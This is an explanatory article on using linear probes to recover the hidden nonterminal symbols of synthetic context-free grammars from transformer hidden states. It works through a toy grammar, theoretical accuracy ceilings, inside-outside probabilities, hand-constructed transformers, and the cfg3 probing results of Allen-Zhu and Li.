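# Probing Transformers for the Hidden Symbols of Synthetic Context-Free Grammars

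## Grammars, hidden symbols and probes

Linguists describe sentences as phrases inside phrases, and compilers treat program code similarly. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, receives only the sequence of tokens. Researchers have long asked whether a network that learns to predict tokens also represents the phrases internally. One way to study this is to write an artificial grammar, train a transformer on strings that the grammar generates, and then fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the network's internal vectors. If the probe can identify the grammar's phrases in new strings, those vectors carry information about symbols that never appeared in the training data.

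### A grammar small enough to write out

The grammars in these experiments are context-free. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define such a grammar by a set of nonterminal symbols, a set of terminal symbols, a set of rules and a start symbol, which is one of the nonterminals. Each rule allows a single nonterminal to be replaced by a sequence of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it (hence "context-free"). The finished string contains only terminals. Nonterminals are used only in constructing it, and they are the hidden symbols that researchers probe for. Noam Chomsky formalised the idea in 1956, and John Backus did so independently in 1959. A probabilistic context-free grammar also gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for a given nonterminal sum to 1.

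Here is a toy example, with start symbol S, in which every choice has probability 1/2:

- S becomes A B, or B A
- A becomes a b, or a b b
- B becomes a a, or a b

Generating a string takes three binary choices, so there are eight ways to do it, each with probability 1/8. Two of the eight produce the same string, so the grammar generates seven distinct strings.

| String | How it arises | Probability |
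|---|---|---|
| abaa | A = ab, B = aa | 1/8 |
| abbaa | A = abb, B = aa | 1/8 |
| abbab | A = abb, B = ab | 1/8 |
| aaab | B = aa, A = ab | 1/8 |
| aaabb | B = aa, A = abb | 1/8 |
| ababb | B = ab, A = abb | 1/8 |
| abab | A = ab, B = ab; or B = ab, A = ab | 1/4 |

A string's parse tree records which rule replaced which symbol, with S at the top and the terminals at the bottom. A constituent is the substring produced from one nonterminal. In abbaa, the constituent of A is abb and that of B is aa. A symbol's level is its depth in the tree, counted from the root, with S at level 1, A and B at level 2, and the terminals at level 3. This grammar is layered because every symbol belongs to exactly one level and each rule replaces a symbol with symbols from the next level down.

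Two kinds of label follow for each token. Its ancestor label at a given level is the nonterminal whose constituent contains it. A token is a boundary at a given level if it is the last token of a constituent there. For abbaa the full set of labels looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | b | a | a |
| Ancestor at level 1 | S | S | S | S | S |
| Ancestor at level 2 | A | A | A | B | B |
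| Boundary at level 1 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Boundary at level 2 | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The labels are interesting to probe because the grammar is ambiguous, so a token alone doesn't determine its label. The string abab has two parse trees with the same boundaries, and even a reader who has the whole string and the rules can only guess whether the first half is an A or a B. A milder ambiguity affects strings with a single parse. The opening ab is an A in abaa but a B in ababb, and a reader needs the later tokens to tell which. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built their grammars around this local ambiguity because, they argue, a greedy reader can match brackets or parse Python without encountering it.

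### What the transformer holds, and how it learns

A transformer is a stack of layers that keeps one vector for each token position. The small GPT-2 design that Allen-Zhu and Li used has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each vector starts as a code for its token, and each layer updates the vectors in two steps. Attention adds to each position a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. A position's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, so running abbaa through this model produces sixty hidden states, five per layer. The vector at the third token starts as a code for b and, after some attention, can also reflect the preceding ab, but the design doesn't reserve a place for A or B.

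GPT-style models learn from left to right. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that follows. Attention reaches only backwards, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. Masked-token training, used for Google's BERT and its relatives, blanks out some tokens and has the model predict them from the tokens on both sides. For the third token of abbaa, an ideal left-to-right model is given only ab and should assign b a probability of 1/3, because strings that begin with ab have a total probability of 3/4 and strings that begin with abb have 1/4. An ideal masked-token model is given ab before the gap and aa after it, and should assign b a probability of 1, since no other string fits.

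A left-to-right model's hidden states depend only on the tokens so far, which limits what a probe can find. The states after the first two tokens of abaa and ababb are identical, although those tokens belong to an A in one string and to a B in the other. No probe of those states can be right about both. The posterior ceiling, which is the best accuracy possible from the available tokens, can therefore be well below 100 percent.

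### How a linear probe works

To fit a probe, the researcher freezes the transformer's weights and runs it on a set of strings. For each token, the researcher stores the hidden state *h* from one layer and the label to predict, such as the ancestor at level 2. A linear probe computes scores for the possible labels as *Wh + c*, where *W* is a matrix with one row per label and *c* is a list of constants, and predicts the label with the highest score. To fit it, the researcher converts the scores to probabilities and adjusts *W* and *c* step by step to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With two labels, A and B, this amounts to finding one direction in the 768-dimensional space of hidden states along which the A tokens lie towards one end and the B tokens towards the other. For boundaries, the labels are yes and no, and the procedure is otherwise the same.

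The probe's accuracy is the share of tokens it labels correctly in strings that were not used to fit it. The toy grammar is too small for this test. Its seven strings contain 32 tokens in total, far fewer than the probe has weights, and fitting the probe on all seven would leave no new strings to test it on. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that their hardest grammar generates more than 10^80 strings, so a fresh sample will practically never repeat one from the training data.

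Fitting a probe is ordinary supervised learning. Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell, in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), say that a probe differs from a parser mainly in the researcher's intent. Researchers build a parser to get the highest possible accuracy, but they train a probe to learn what the hidden states already contain. A powerful classifier makes this harder to determine, because it might work out the phrases itself from vectors that record only the tokens, so probes tend to be linear, or at least small. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, add the practical criterion that a probe should score poorly on token vectors that carry no context and well on those that do.

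Even then the result answers a narrower question than the one people usually have in mind. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about his own method, the computer scientist John Hewitt concedes that a probe cannot establish whether a model has learned a phenomenon. It can establish only whether the model encodes the phenomenon in a form that this particular probe can extract. (Whether the model uses that information is a separate matter, which takes interventions to settle.)

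### Two early studies

The approach predates its use on transformers. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks*, which extends a 2016 workshop paper, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) applied what they called diagnostic classifiers to recurrent networks. These networks process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a single hidden vector forward. They were trained to output the value of nested arithmetic expressions with every bracket written out. The researchers wanted to know how the most successful type of recurrent network did this well with a hidden vector of just 15 numbers.

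The two candidate procedures were recursive and cumulative. The recursive one evaluates each bracket separately and stacks the intermediate results. The cumulative one keeps a running total and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. Both give the right answer, so only their intermediate values distinguish them. Just after the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive procedure holds −1, the value of the current bracket, and the cumulative one holds 6. Hupkes and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict each sequence of values from the hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the cumulative procedure and 0.52 for the recursive one.

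That comparison is more informative than either figure alone, because each hypothesis provides a baseline for judging the other. But the fit was far from perfect. The cumulative classifiers did well on expressions that nest to the left and badly on those that nest to the right, which is odd because the cumulative procedure does not need its stack when the nesting is to the right. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative procedure.

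Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, took probing to whole parse trees, in English and on BERT. Their target was the dependency tree, which links words directly to other words and has no nonterminals at all. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", *store* stands right next to *was* but lies four links away from it in the tree, while *chef* is one link away. The structural probe is a matrix *M*, fitted so that for every pair of words in a sentence

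‖*M*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖² ≈ the number of links between word *i* and word *j*.

Joining the words by the shortest predicted distances then gives a tree, which can be compared with the one in the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences. On the best layer of BERT's large version, the probe recovered 82.5 percent of the true links, ignoring their direction. Linking each word to the next recovered 48.9 percent. A stronger baseline, a recurrent layer with random weights on top of context-free word vectors, reached 59.8 percent, so only about 23 points of the probe's score can plausibly be credited to training. The relevant information was also quite compact, since enlarging *M* beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024, brought no further gain.

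The structural probe is still used. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows the same protocol layer by layer, with *M* fixed at 64 dimensions. But what the probe detects is disputed. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examines two such probes because it was unclear whether they detect abstract syntax or some mixture of heuristics and word statistics.

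### Why make the language up

That dispute is hard to settle in English because grammar and meaning are correlated. A probe that links *chef* to *food* may be relying on what chefs do. Maudslay and Cotterell tested this with sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, and the probes' parsing performance dropped significantly. Zhao and colleagues went further and trained their own masked-token models on text from a probabilistic grammar tailored to English. The rules alone determine which words occur together in such text, so a probe cannot rely on meaning.

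Synthetic grammars also provide better labels. Linguists generally make treebanks by running a parser and correcting its output by hand, and some of their conventions are debatable. Hewitt and Manning mention, for example, the question of which word heads a prepositional phrase. A program that generates strings from a grammar can store the tree as it goes, which gives every token a correct label without hand annotation, in any quantity. However, some correct labels can't be recovered from the string. The toy grammar can produce abab through more than one derivation, and the program records which one it used, but a reader can't determine this from the string alone.

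Synthetic grammars also have exact probabilities, which English lacks. The figure of 1/3 above came from a list of seven strings. Listing 10^80 strings is impossible, but dynamic programming, which solves short stretches of a string first and combines the results into longer ones, can calculate the same kind of probability for large grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li used this to compare their models' next-token predictions with the true probabilities on 20,000 sampled strings. Such a check matters before probing because a probe's failure provides little evidence if the model never learned the language.

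The researcher also controls the grammar's difficulty, and the two groups chose differently. Allen-Zhu and Li considered grammars derived from the Penn Treebank too easy, with strings of 28 tokens on average and little local ambiguity; a tiny GPT-2 with about 100,000 parameters can learn one to good accuracy. Their own grammars have seven levels and produce strings of up to 729 tokens. They also kept these grammars layered so that there would be one canonical tree to look for, and they do not claim that their results cover all context-free grammars. English isn't layered. A noun phrase can contain another noun phrase, so the same symbol can appear at several depths in one sentence, and "the ancestor at level 2" is no longer a natural target for a probe. The English-like grammar of Zhao and colleagues also allows this nesting, and they probe for parse trees and the probabilities of particular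 stretches of text instead.

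## What theory says the hidden states can and must contain

Because the researcher writes the grammar, they can also calculate, without a neural network, how well a perfect reader would predict any label. No probe can score higher than this.

### How high a probe can score

Suppose a reader must name the level-2 ancestor, either A or B, of the first token in a string from the toy grammar. The grammar has eight equally likely derivations, and the ancestor is A in four of them. The first token is always a, so a reader who sees only that token can only guess. If the second token is also a, the ancestor must be B, because A never produces aa. Two derivations begin this way. The other six begin with ab, and the ancestor is A in four of them, so the best policy is to answer A and be wrong in the other two. A reader who sees both tokens is therefore right in six of the eight derivations.

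| Tokens the reader has | Derivations labelled correctly | Posterior ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| First two | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| First three | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| First four | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Whole string | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |

The third token makes no difference on average. After abb the ancestor is certainly A, but after aba the two labels are tied. The last eighth is out of reach for any reader, because abab has two parses. In general the ceiling is

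Σₓ *P*(*x*) · max_y *P*(*y* | *x*),

where *x* runs over everything the reader might have in front of it and *y* over the labels.

A probe that reads a left-to-right model's hidden state at token 2 can identify the first token's ancestor at most 75 percent of the time, because that state depends only on the first two tokens. A full-sequence probe can reach 87.5 percent because it combines the hidden states of all positions, using weights that depend only on position, and so has information from the whole string. Judging either probe against a standard of 100 percent would underrate it.

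Because the left context often leaves a label open, Allen-Zhu and Li also probe single positions at the ends of constituents, where the tokens so far include the whole phrase. Even there, the label may not be recoverable. After ab, A leads B by four derivations to two. Learning that a constituent ends at token 2 eliminates the two strings that begin with abb, both of which start with an A, and leaves the labels tied. In the four remaining derivations, ab is an A in abaa and in one derivation of abab, and a B in ababb and in the other derivation of abab. The ceiling at boundaries therefore needs its own calculation for each grammar.

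In the toy grammar, this tie arises because A and B share a rule. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, study random layered grammars without shared rules, so any pair or triple of symbols has at most one parent. These grammars can still be ambiguous, because three adjacent symbols may be one constituent of length three, or a constituent of length two followed by the beginning of the next. They call this local ambiguity, and distinguish it from global ambiguity, where the whole string is compatible with more than one root symbol.

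Global ambiguity also sets a minimum for the loss. In the toy grammar, the string is abab a quarter of the time, and reading all of it still leaves one bit of uncertainty about the first token's ancestor. Other strings leave none, so no classifier can have an average cross-entropy loss below 0.25 bits. Parley and colleagues calculated such minimums for their own grammars and then trained convolutional networks on labelled examples to predict the top symbol. In grammars that used 60 or 80 percent of all possible pairs and triples, the loss levelled off at the calculated value. A network that stops improving well short of perfect accuracy may therefore already be as accurate as the ambiguity allows.

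### Inside and outside probabilities

For grammars too large to list, the standard dynamic programming method uses two quantities. The inside probability α(*X*, *i*, *j*) is the probability that nonterminal *X* generates exactly the tokens from position *i* to position *j*. The outside probability β(*X*, *i*, *j*) is the joint probability that the grammar puts an *X* over those positions and generates all the tokens around them, so it doesn't depend on the tokens at those positions.

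Inside probabilities build up from short stretches to long ones. For rules with two symbols on the right,

α(*X*, *i*, *j*) = Σ *P*(*X* → *Y Z*) · α(*Y*, *i*, *k*) · α(*Z*, *k*+1, *j*),

where the sum runs over all such rules and all split points *k*. A terminal has an inside probability of 1 over itself and 0 over any other token. Rules with three symbols need a second split point but work in the same way.

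Outside probabilities go from the top down, starting from β(*S*, 1, *n*) = 1 for a string of *n* tokens. An *X* can be the left or the right child of its parent *Y*, which gives two sums:

β(*X*, *i*, *j*) = Σ *P*(*Y* → *X Z*) · α(*Z*, *j*+1, *k*) · β(*Y*, *i*, *k*) + Σ *P*(*Y* → *Z X*) · α(*Z*, *k*, *i*−1) · β(*Y*, *k*, *j*).

The product α · β is the probability that the grammar produces this string with an *X* over this stretch. Dividing by the probability of the string, α(*S*, 1, *n*), gives the posterior probability of the label. The table shows this calculation for the opening ab in two strings.

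| For tokens 1 and 2 | abab | ababb |
|---|---|---|
| Inside probability of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Outside probability of A | 1/4 | 0 |
| Inside probability of B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Outside probability of B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of the string | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Posterior probability of A | 1/2 | 0 |
| Posterior probability of B | 1/2 | 1 |

The outside probability of A in abab, for example, is the chance of the rule S → A B (1/2) times the chance that B generates the remaining ab (1/2). In ababb it is zero, because B can't generate abb. The inside probabilities are the same in both columns, since they depend only on the tokens ab. A left-to-right model could therefore hold them at token 2. It couldn't hold these outside probabilities there, because they depend on tokens that come later. The most it could have is the posterior averaged over all possible continuations. For a constituent that covers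 exactly tokens 1 and 2, that average comes to 1/3 for A and 1/3 for B. (In the remaining third of cases the string begins with abb, and the first constituent runs on to token 3.)

### What a perfect predictor needs

For masked-token training the link to these quantities is direct. Zhao and colleagues use grammars in which every word comes from a nonterminal of its own. Since the outside probability over a gap doesn't depend on the missing word, the ideal probability of word *w* at position *i* is proportional to

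Σ *P*(*X* → *w*) · β(*X*, *i*, *i*), summed over the nonterminals *X*.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the inside-outside algorithm reaches the lowest possible masked-token loss on text from such a grammar. The algorithm is therefore sufficient for optimal prediction, but it isn't necessary, because any procedure that outputs the same probabilities has the same loss, whatever it computes along the way. They leave the extension to left-to-right models like GPT as an open question.

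A left-to-right model has to output the distribution of the next token, which it can sometimes do without knowing the grammar's labels. In the toy grammar, the prefixes aa and abb are both always followed by an a. The prefix aa is a complete B with an A still to come, while abb is a complete A with a B still to come. A perfect predictor gives the same output for both, so its final hidden states after the two prefixes could be identical, and no probe on those states could then tell whether an A or a B had just ended.

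The two prefixes do differ in what follows the next token. After aa the rest of the string is ab or abb, and after abb it is aa or ab. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction for random processes, puts two pasts in the same causal state when they lead to the same prediction of the whole future (*Taxonomy of Prediction*, 2025). *Computational Mechanics* proves that causal states are minimal, meaning that any summary of the past that predicts the future equally well also determines the causal state, though it may contain other information too.

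By this standard aa and abb are in different states, and the difference happens to match the labels, but this isn't true in general. Five strings of the toy grammar (abaa, abbaa, abbab, aaabb and ababb) can only be followed by the end of the string, so they all belong to one causal state. The last constituent is a B in the first three and an A in the other two, but that label no longer matters for prediction.

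A single position in a transformer doesn't even need to hold the causal state. A recurrent network has to separate aa from abb in its single vector, or later predictions will suffer, but a transformer can attend to the earlier tokens again at the next step and work out the difference then. For perfect prediction, the final hidden state at each position strictly needs to contain only the distribution of the next token. If a probe also finds the ancestor label there, it reveals something about how the trained model computes that the training objective alone didn't guarantee.

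### One language, several grammars

Causal states depend only on the probabilities of the strings, while nonterminals depend on how somebody chose to write the grammar. Each of the three grammars below generates the seven toy strings with exactly the same probabilities. The second splits A into a short and a long version. The third has one symbol for each kind of phrase, so it merges the ab that came from A with the ab that came from B.

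| | Original | A split in two | Regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | A → ab or abb; B → aa or ab | A₁ → ab; A₂ → abb; B → aa or ab | C → ab; D → abb; E → aa |
| Rules for S | AB, BA (1/2 each) | A₁B, A₂B, BA₁, BA₂ (1/4 each) | CC (1/4); CD, CE, DC, DE, EC, ED (1/8 each) |
| Ceiling for token 1's ancestor from two tokens | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Ceiling from the whole string | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

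A transformer trained on these strings would receive the same data under all three grammars. The ceilings still differ, and in the regrouped grammar abab is no longer ambiguous. All three grammars are layered, so layering doesn't help to choose between them. The strings don't fix the phrases either, because a grammar could also rewrite S directly as one of the seven strings and have no level-2 constituents. The splitting trick works on any grammar. It gives a nonterminal two names with the same rules, and a coin flip chooses the name at each use. The strings don't change, and no reader could recover the new labels.

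This limits what successful decoding can show. Suppose a model internally represents the regrouped symbols C, D and E, and a researcher probes it for A and B. The probe can score the first token +1 if the first phrase is D or −1 if it is E, then add 1 if the second phrase is E or subtract 1 if it is D. A positive score means A and a negative one means B. This rule is right for every string except abab, where the score is zero and does not determine the label. A full-sequence linear probe could therefore label A and B at their ceiling of 87.5 percent, even though the model does not represent that grouping of phrases. The accuracy would show that A and B are decodable, but not that the model uses the grammar they belong to.

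Unlimited data can also fail to determine a grammar's rule probabilities, even when the number of symbols is known and differences in their names are ignored. Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, tested this by picking probabilities at random and calculating how the distribution of strings responds to small changes in each. If some combination of changes leaves every string's probability the same, no amount of data can distinguish the alternatives. They found this for general probabilistic grammars at string lengths of three, four and five, and they believe it holds at every length. When a rule chooses its left and right symbols independently, the probabilities can be identified from sufficiently long strings. Their grammars reuse the same symbols at every depth, however, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to layered grammars.

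Parley and colleagues, however, give an algorithm that recovers the rules of their random layered grammars, up to the names of the symbols, when the vocabulary is large. Two pairs of tokens with the same parent correlate in the same way with the symbol at the top of the tree, so the algorithm can find the parents by clustering pairs by their correlations. It then repeats the process one level up. The algorithm is given the top symbol as a label for every string, while a next-token predictor is not. Still, the symbols that generate the strings produce distinctive statistical patterns, which is a reason to expect a network to form something like those symbols.

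### A transformer built by hand

This leaves open whether a transformer of reasonable size could represent the symbols at all. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) answer that question in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* by setting the weights by hand. Their theorem covers grammars without recursion in which every path from the root to a token has the same number of steps, *d*, and all the rules for a given nonterminal have the same length. For each such grammar, they construct a left-to-right transformer that predicts which tokens may come next.

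The construction depends on the shape of the parse tree, meaning the tree with its labels erased. Knowing the shape makes parsing easy because it determines which tokens are siblings. The transformer therefore has a separate attention head in every block, and a separate set of *d* coordinates in its hidden states, for each possible shape. In the first block, the head for a given shape gathers the tokens that would be siblings under that shape, using weights that depend only on position. The feed-forward network then acts as a lookup table, matching the siblings to the right-hand side of a rule and writing a number for the parent symbol into the next coordinate. The second block does the same for groups of parents, and so on up the tree, leaving the lower coordinates unchanged. After *d* blocks, the hidden state at the latest token records, for each shape, which finished constituents do not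 yet have all their siblings.

A second stage works back down the tree. It consists of 5*d* + 7 feed-forward layers, which determine what symbols could come next near the root, then what symbols those could begin with one level down, until only terminals remain. With *c* for the number of tree shapes, *M* for the largest number of rules at any one level and *B* for the length of the longest rule, the costs are:

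- *d* transformer blocks, each with *c* attention heads and *M* feed-forward neurons
- hidden states of *cd* numbers
- at most 4*cBM*² neurons in each of the later feed-forward layers

The toy grammar falls outside the theorem because A can become two tokens or three. The proof also assumes that the shape and the children determine the parent, but in the toy grammar ab can come from A or B. The regrouped grammar has neither problem. It has two steps and three tree shapes, so the construction would need two blocks of three heads each, hidden states of six numbers, and 17 further feed-forward layers. That transformer would predict the toy language correctly, and the symbols in its coordinates would be C, D and E.

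For seven strings this is absurdly elaborate. The benefit comes with deep grammars, as a comparison with an earlier construction shows. Zhao and colleagues built a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm on strings of up to *L* tokens. Its first *L* layers compute the inside probabilities of longer and longer stretches, and the rest compute the outside probabilities in the opposite order, for a total of 2*L* − 1 layers. If a grammar has six steps and strings of up to 729 tokens, that means 1,457 layers. Nandakumar and colleagues would need six blocks and 37 feed-forward layers. (The two do different jobs, since the inside-outside construction computes exact probabilities and has access to the whole string.)

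Width is the difficulty for both. For an English grammar with 1,600 nonterminals and sentences of 25 tokens, the inside-outside construction needs 1,600 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 80,000 numbers, compared with 12 and 768 in BERT. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of heads to 15 by tracking only the most frequent nonterminals and compressing their probabilities. This moderately lowered the F1 score on the Penn Treebank, which measures the overlap between predicted and true phrases, from 78.8 to 71.3.

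In the newer construction, *c* adds the most to the transformer's size. If every symbol can have either two or three children, a tree with six steps has about 10^88 possible shapes, and the construction needs an attention head for each. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on *c* rules out tight bounds for something like the Penn Treebank. They also present their bounds as predicting that GPT-2 could learn the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li without exponential growth in size, which is hard to accept. The theorem doesn't cover the example grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, because its start symbol can become either two or three symbols. Splitting symbols by rule length would bring the grammar closer to the required form but wouldn't reduce the number of shapes.

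The theorem's result about linear probes also covers only a fixed tree shape. For that shape, each level of the grammar has its own coordinate and different symbols get different numbers there, so a linear probe can separate them. This fits the finding that linear probes recover nonterminals from trained models. But an ordinary probe has to label strings of many shapes with a single set of weights, and the argument doesn't show that one linear function can pick out the right set of coordinates and then read it.

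The definition of success is also lenient, since it limits only the total probability the model gives to tokens the grammar forbids. After ab in the toy language, a model that gave b almost no probability would pass, although the true probability is 1/3. The theorem therefore doesn't show that these coordinates are enough to predict the true probabilities.

The main limitation of both constructions is that they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent finds them. Allen-Zhu and Li, writing about their own setting, find it unsatisfying to show merely that a transformer can parse by dynamic programming. They also note that a parser can carry out the same dynamic programming in exponentially many orders, so even a model that does parse might not match any particular version of the algorithm. Trained networks probably also pack information more densely than the hand-built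 transformer, which reserves separate coordinates for every shape and level. They are thought to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. Nandakumar and colleagues leave open how training would produce such a compressed code for a grammar.

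## Reading ancestors and boundaries from GPT-style models

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-sized models on grammars of their own design to test whether ordinary training makes a transformer encode a grammar's symbols. They posted the study in 2023 and published the journal version in 2025.

### The cfg3 grammars

Their main grammars have seven levels and form a family called cfg3. The five hard ones have three terminals and three nonterminals at each of levels 2 to 6. Every rule produces two or three symbols, so strings have 64 to 729 tokens. The rules for a given symbol are equally likely, and the grammars differ mainly in how many rules each nonterminal has.

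| Grammar | Rules per nonterminal | Median length | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 2, with no symbol next to a copy of itself | 278 | 342 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 | 386 |
| cfg3h | 2 or 3 | 238 | 300 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 | 341 |
| cfg3f | 3 or 4 | 247 | 364 |

More rules make a grammar harder because there are only 36 possible right-hand sides (nine pairs and 27 triples), and the more of them a grammar uses, the more often neighbouring symbols look like a constituent by accident. At each of levels 2 to 6, cfg3b has six rules and cfg3f has between nine and twelve. In the example grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, the nonterminal 7 can become 3 1 2, but not every 3 1 2 comes from a 7. The same tokens occur inside 3 3 1 2 2 1, where an 8 has produced 3 3 1 and a 7 has produced 2 2 1, and inside 3 3 1 2, where a 9 has produced 3 3 and an 8 has produced 1 2.

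The family also includes two grammars, cfg3e1 and cfg3e2, with many more symbols, up to 81 at one level. These are easy because, with this many symbols, a given pair or triple usually has only one possible parent.

The standard model was GPT-2 small, which has 86 million weights in this setting and adds a code for each token's absolute position to the token's vector. Two variants make attention depend on the distance between tokens. One uses trained codes for each distance ("relative" attention), and the other rotates the vectors by an angle that grows with position ("rotary"). For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li trained DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, at the same depth and width. It attends in both directions and was trained to predict masked tokens, with 15 percent of the tokens masked.

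Each GPT model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 96 windows of 512 tokens, or 4.9 billion tokens in total. Every string was new, so no model could improve by memorising its training set. A fixed training set of 100 million tokens led to similar conclusions. Allen-Zhu and Li ran each setting only once and give no confidence intervals, because they preferred to use the computing time for more grammars and designs. A half-point gap between two models on one grammar therefore means little, though a gap that recurs across grammars is more reliable.

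Before probing, Allen-Zhu and Li checked that the models had learned the language. They had each model generate strings from scratch or continue them from the first 50 tokens, then ran a parser on the results. Most models produced valid strings almost every time, but the standard GPT did not learn cfg3g and cfg3f well. They describe cfg3f as at the limit of what a network of this size can learn.

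They also checked that the models weren't just reproducing a small set of memorised patterns. If 20,000 samples contain no duplicates, there are probably at least on the order of 20,000², or 400 million, possible outputs, which is more than the number of weights in the model. On cfg3f, the trained models' samples were that diverse even within parts of the tree, such as the sequences of level-5 symbols below the start symbol.

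### A linear probe that reads the whole string

In a left-to-right model, a token's own hidden state often comes too early to reveal its ancestors. Level-2 constituents in cfg3f, for example, average about 100 tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore designed the full-sequence probe, which they call multi-head linear probing. For token *i* it computes

*Gᵢ* = Σᵣ Σₖ *wᵣ*(*i*, *k*) · *Fᵣhₖ*,

where *hₖ* is the last-layer hidden state at position *k*, and *r* runs over 16 "heads". The calculation goes as follows:

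1. Each head has its own matrix *Fᵣ*, with one row per nonterminal. Multiplying *hₖ* by this matrix gives position *k* a score for every nonterminal.
2. For token *i*, each head takes a weighted average of these scores over all positions, using the weights *wᵣ*(*i*, *k*).
3. The probe adds up the 16 averages. Among the nonterminals of a given level, the one with the highest total is the predicted ancestor.

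The weights come from trained position vectors. Each position *k* has a vector *pₖᵣ* of 1,024 numbers for each head, and

*wᵣ*(*i*, *k*) = exp(*pᵢᵣ* · *pₖᵣ*) / Σₘ exp(*pᵢᵣ* · *pₘᵣ*).

This is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and has them add up to 1. A transformer's attention also uses softmax, but the probe's weights don't depend on the string's content.

Because of that restriction, the probe has to use the same mixture of positions for every string, wherever the constituents end. In the toy strings abbaa and ababb, for example, the first constituent ends at token 3 and token 2 respectively, but a head that gives position 3 half the weight when it labels token 1 does so for both strings. A probe with ordinary attention could learn to find the end of the constituent and read the label there, which would mean doing some of the parsing itself.

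It may seem odd to call the probe linear when its trained parameters multiply each other, since every *wᵣ* multiplies an *Fᵣ*. But once training has finished, all of these are fixed numbers. They can be combined into a single matrix for each pair of positions,

*M*(*i*, *k*) = Σᵣ *wᵣ*(*i*, *k*) · *Fᵣ*,

and the scores for token *i* are then just the sum of *M*(*i*, *k*)*hₖ* over all positions. The hidden states never multiply each other and never affect the weights, so the scores are linear in the hidden states. They aren't linear in the parameters, which affects only the fitting. For an ordinary linear probe, the training loss has no misleading local minimums. Here it may have some, so a low accuracy could partly reflect an imperfect fit.

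This design keeps the probe small. The last-layer hidden states of a 512-token window contain 512 × 768, or 393,216, numbers. An unrestricted linear probe needs a weight for each of these numbers for every one of the 512 tokens it labels, or about 201 million weights per output class. The position vectors contain 512 × 16 × 1,024, or about 8.4 million, numbers, which all classes share. Each additional class adds one row to each of the 16 matrices, or 12,288 weights in total.

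This probe has fewer parameters than an unrestricted one because it separates where to read from what to read. The softmax isn't responsible for the reduction, since a plain table of position weights for the 16 heads would be smaller still, at about 4.2 million numbers. An unrestricted probe can use a different matrix for every pair of positions, while this one must use mixtures of the same 16 matrices. If it succeeds, the model must encode the labels in much the same way throughout the string.

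Allen-Zhu and Li trained the probe for 30,000 steps on batches of 60 newly generated samples and evaluated it on other new samples. They report that the number of heads and the size of the position vectors made little difference.

### Ancestor accuracy in the last layer

The table shows the percentage of correct ancestor labels on cfg3f, the hardest grammar, and cfg3h, a grammar of medium difficulty. Level 6 is just above the tokens, and level 2 is just below the start symbol.

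| Grammar and model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3f, standard GPT | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| cfg3f, relative GPT | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| cfg3f, rotary GPT | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| cfg3f, DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| cfg3h, standard GPT | 99.7 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 100 |
| cfg3h, relative GPT | 99.7 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 100 |
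| cfg3h, DeBERTa | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100 |

On cfg3b, the easiest of the five, every GPT variant scores 100 percent at every level. The easy grammar cfg3e1 gives the same result even at level 5, where the probe must choose among 81 symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that GPT models encode ancestors and boundaries almost perfectly. This fits most of the grammars but somewhat overstates the result for the standard GPT on cfg3f, where the probe gives one token in seven the wrong level-2 ancestor. Accuracy on cfg3f is still high for symbols that never appeared in the training data, and the same probe on an untrained network gets only 45 to 71 percent on that grammar.

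The standard GPT's scores near the root may be low because it hadn't fully learned the language. The relative and rotary models learned it better, and the probe scores seven to eight points higher on them at level 2. The same ordering appears on cfg3g, where the probe scores 97.3 percent at level 2 on the standard model and 99.0 percent on the other two. Relative attention probably suits these grammars because the training windows cut the strings at random places, so the same phrase can begin at any absolute position while the distances within it stay the same.

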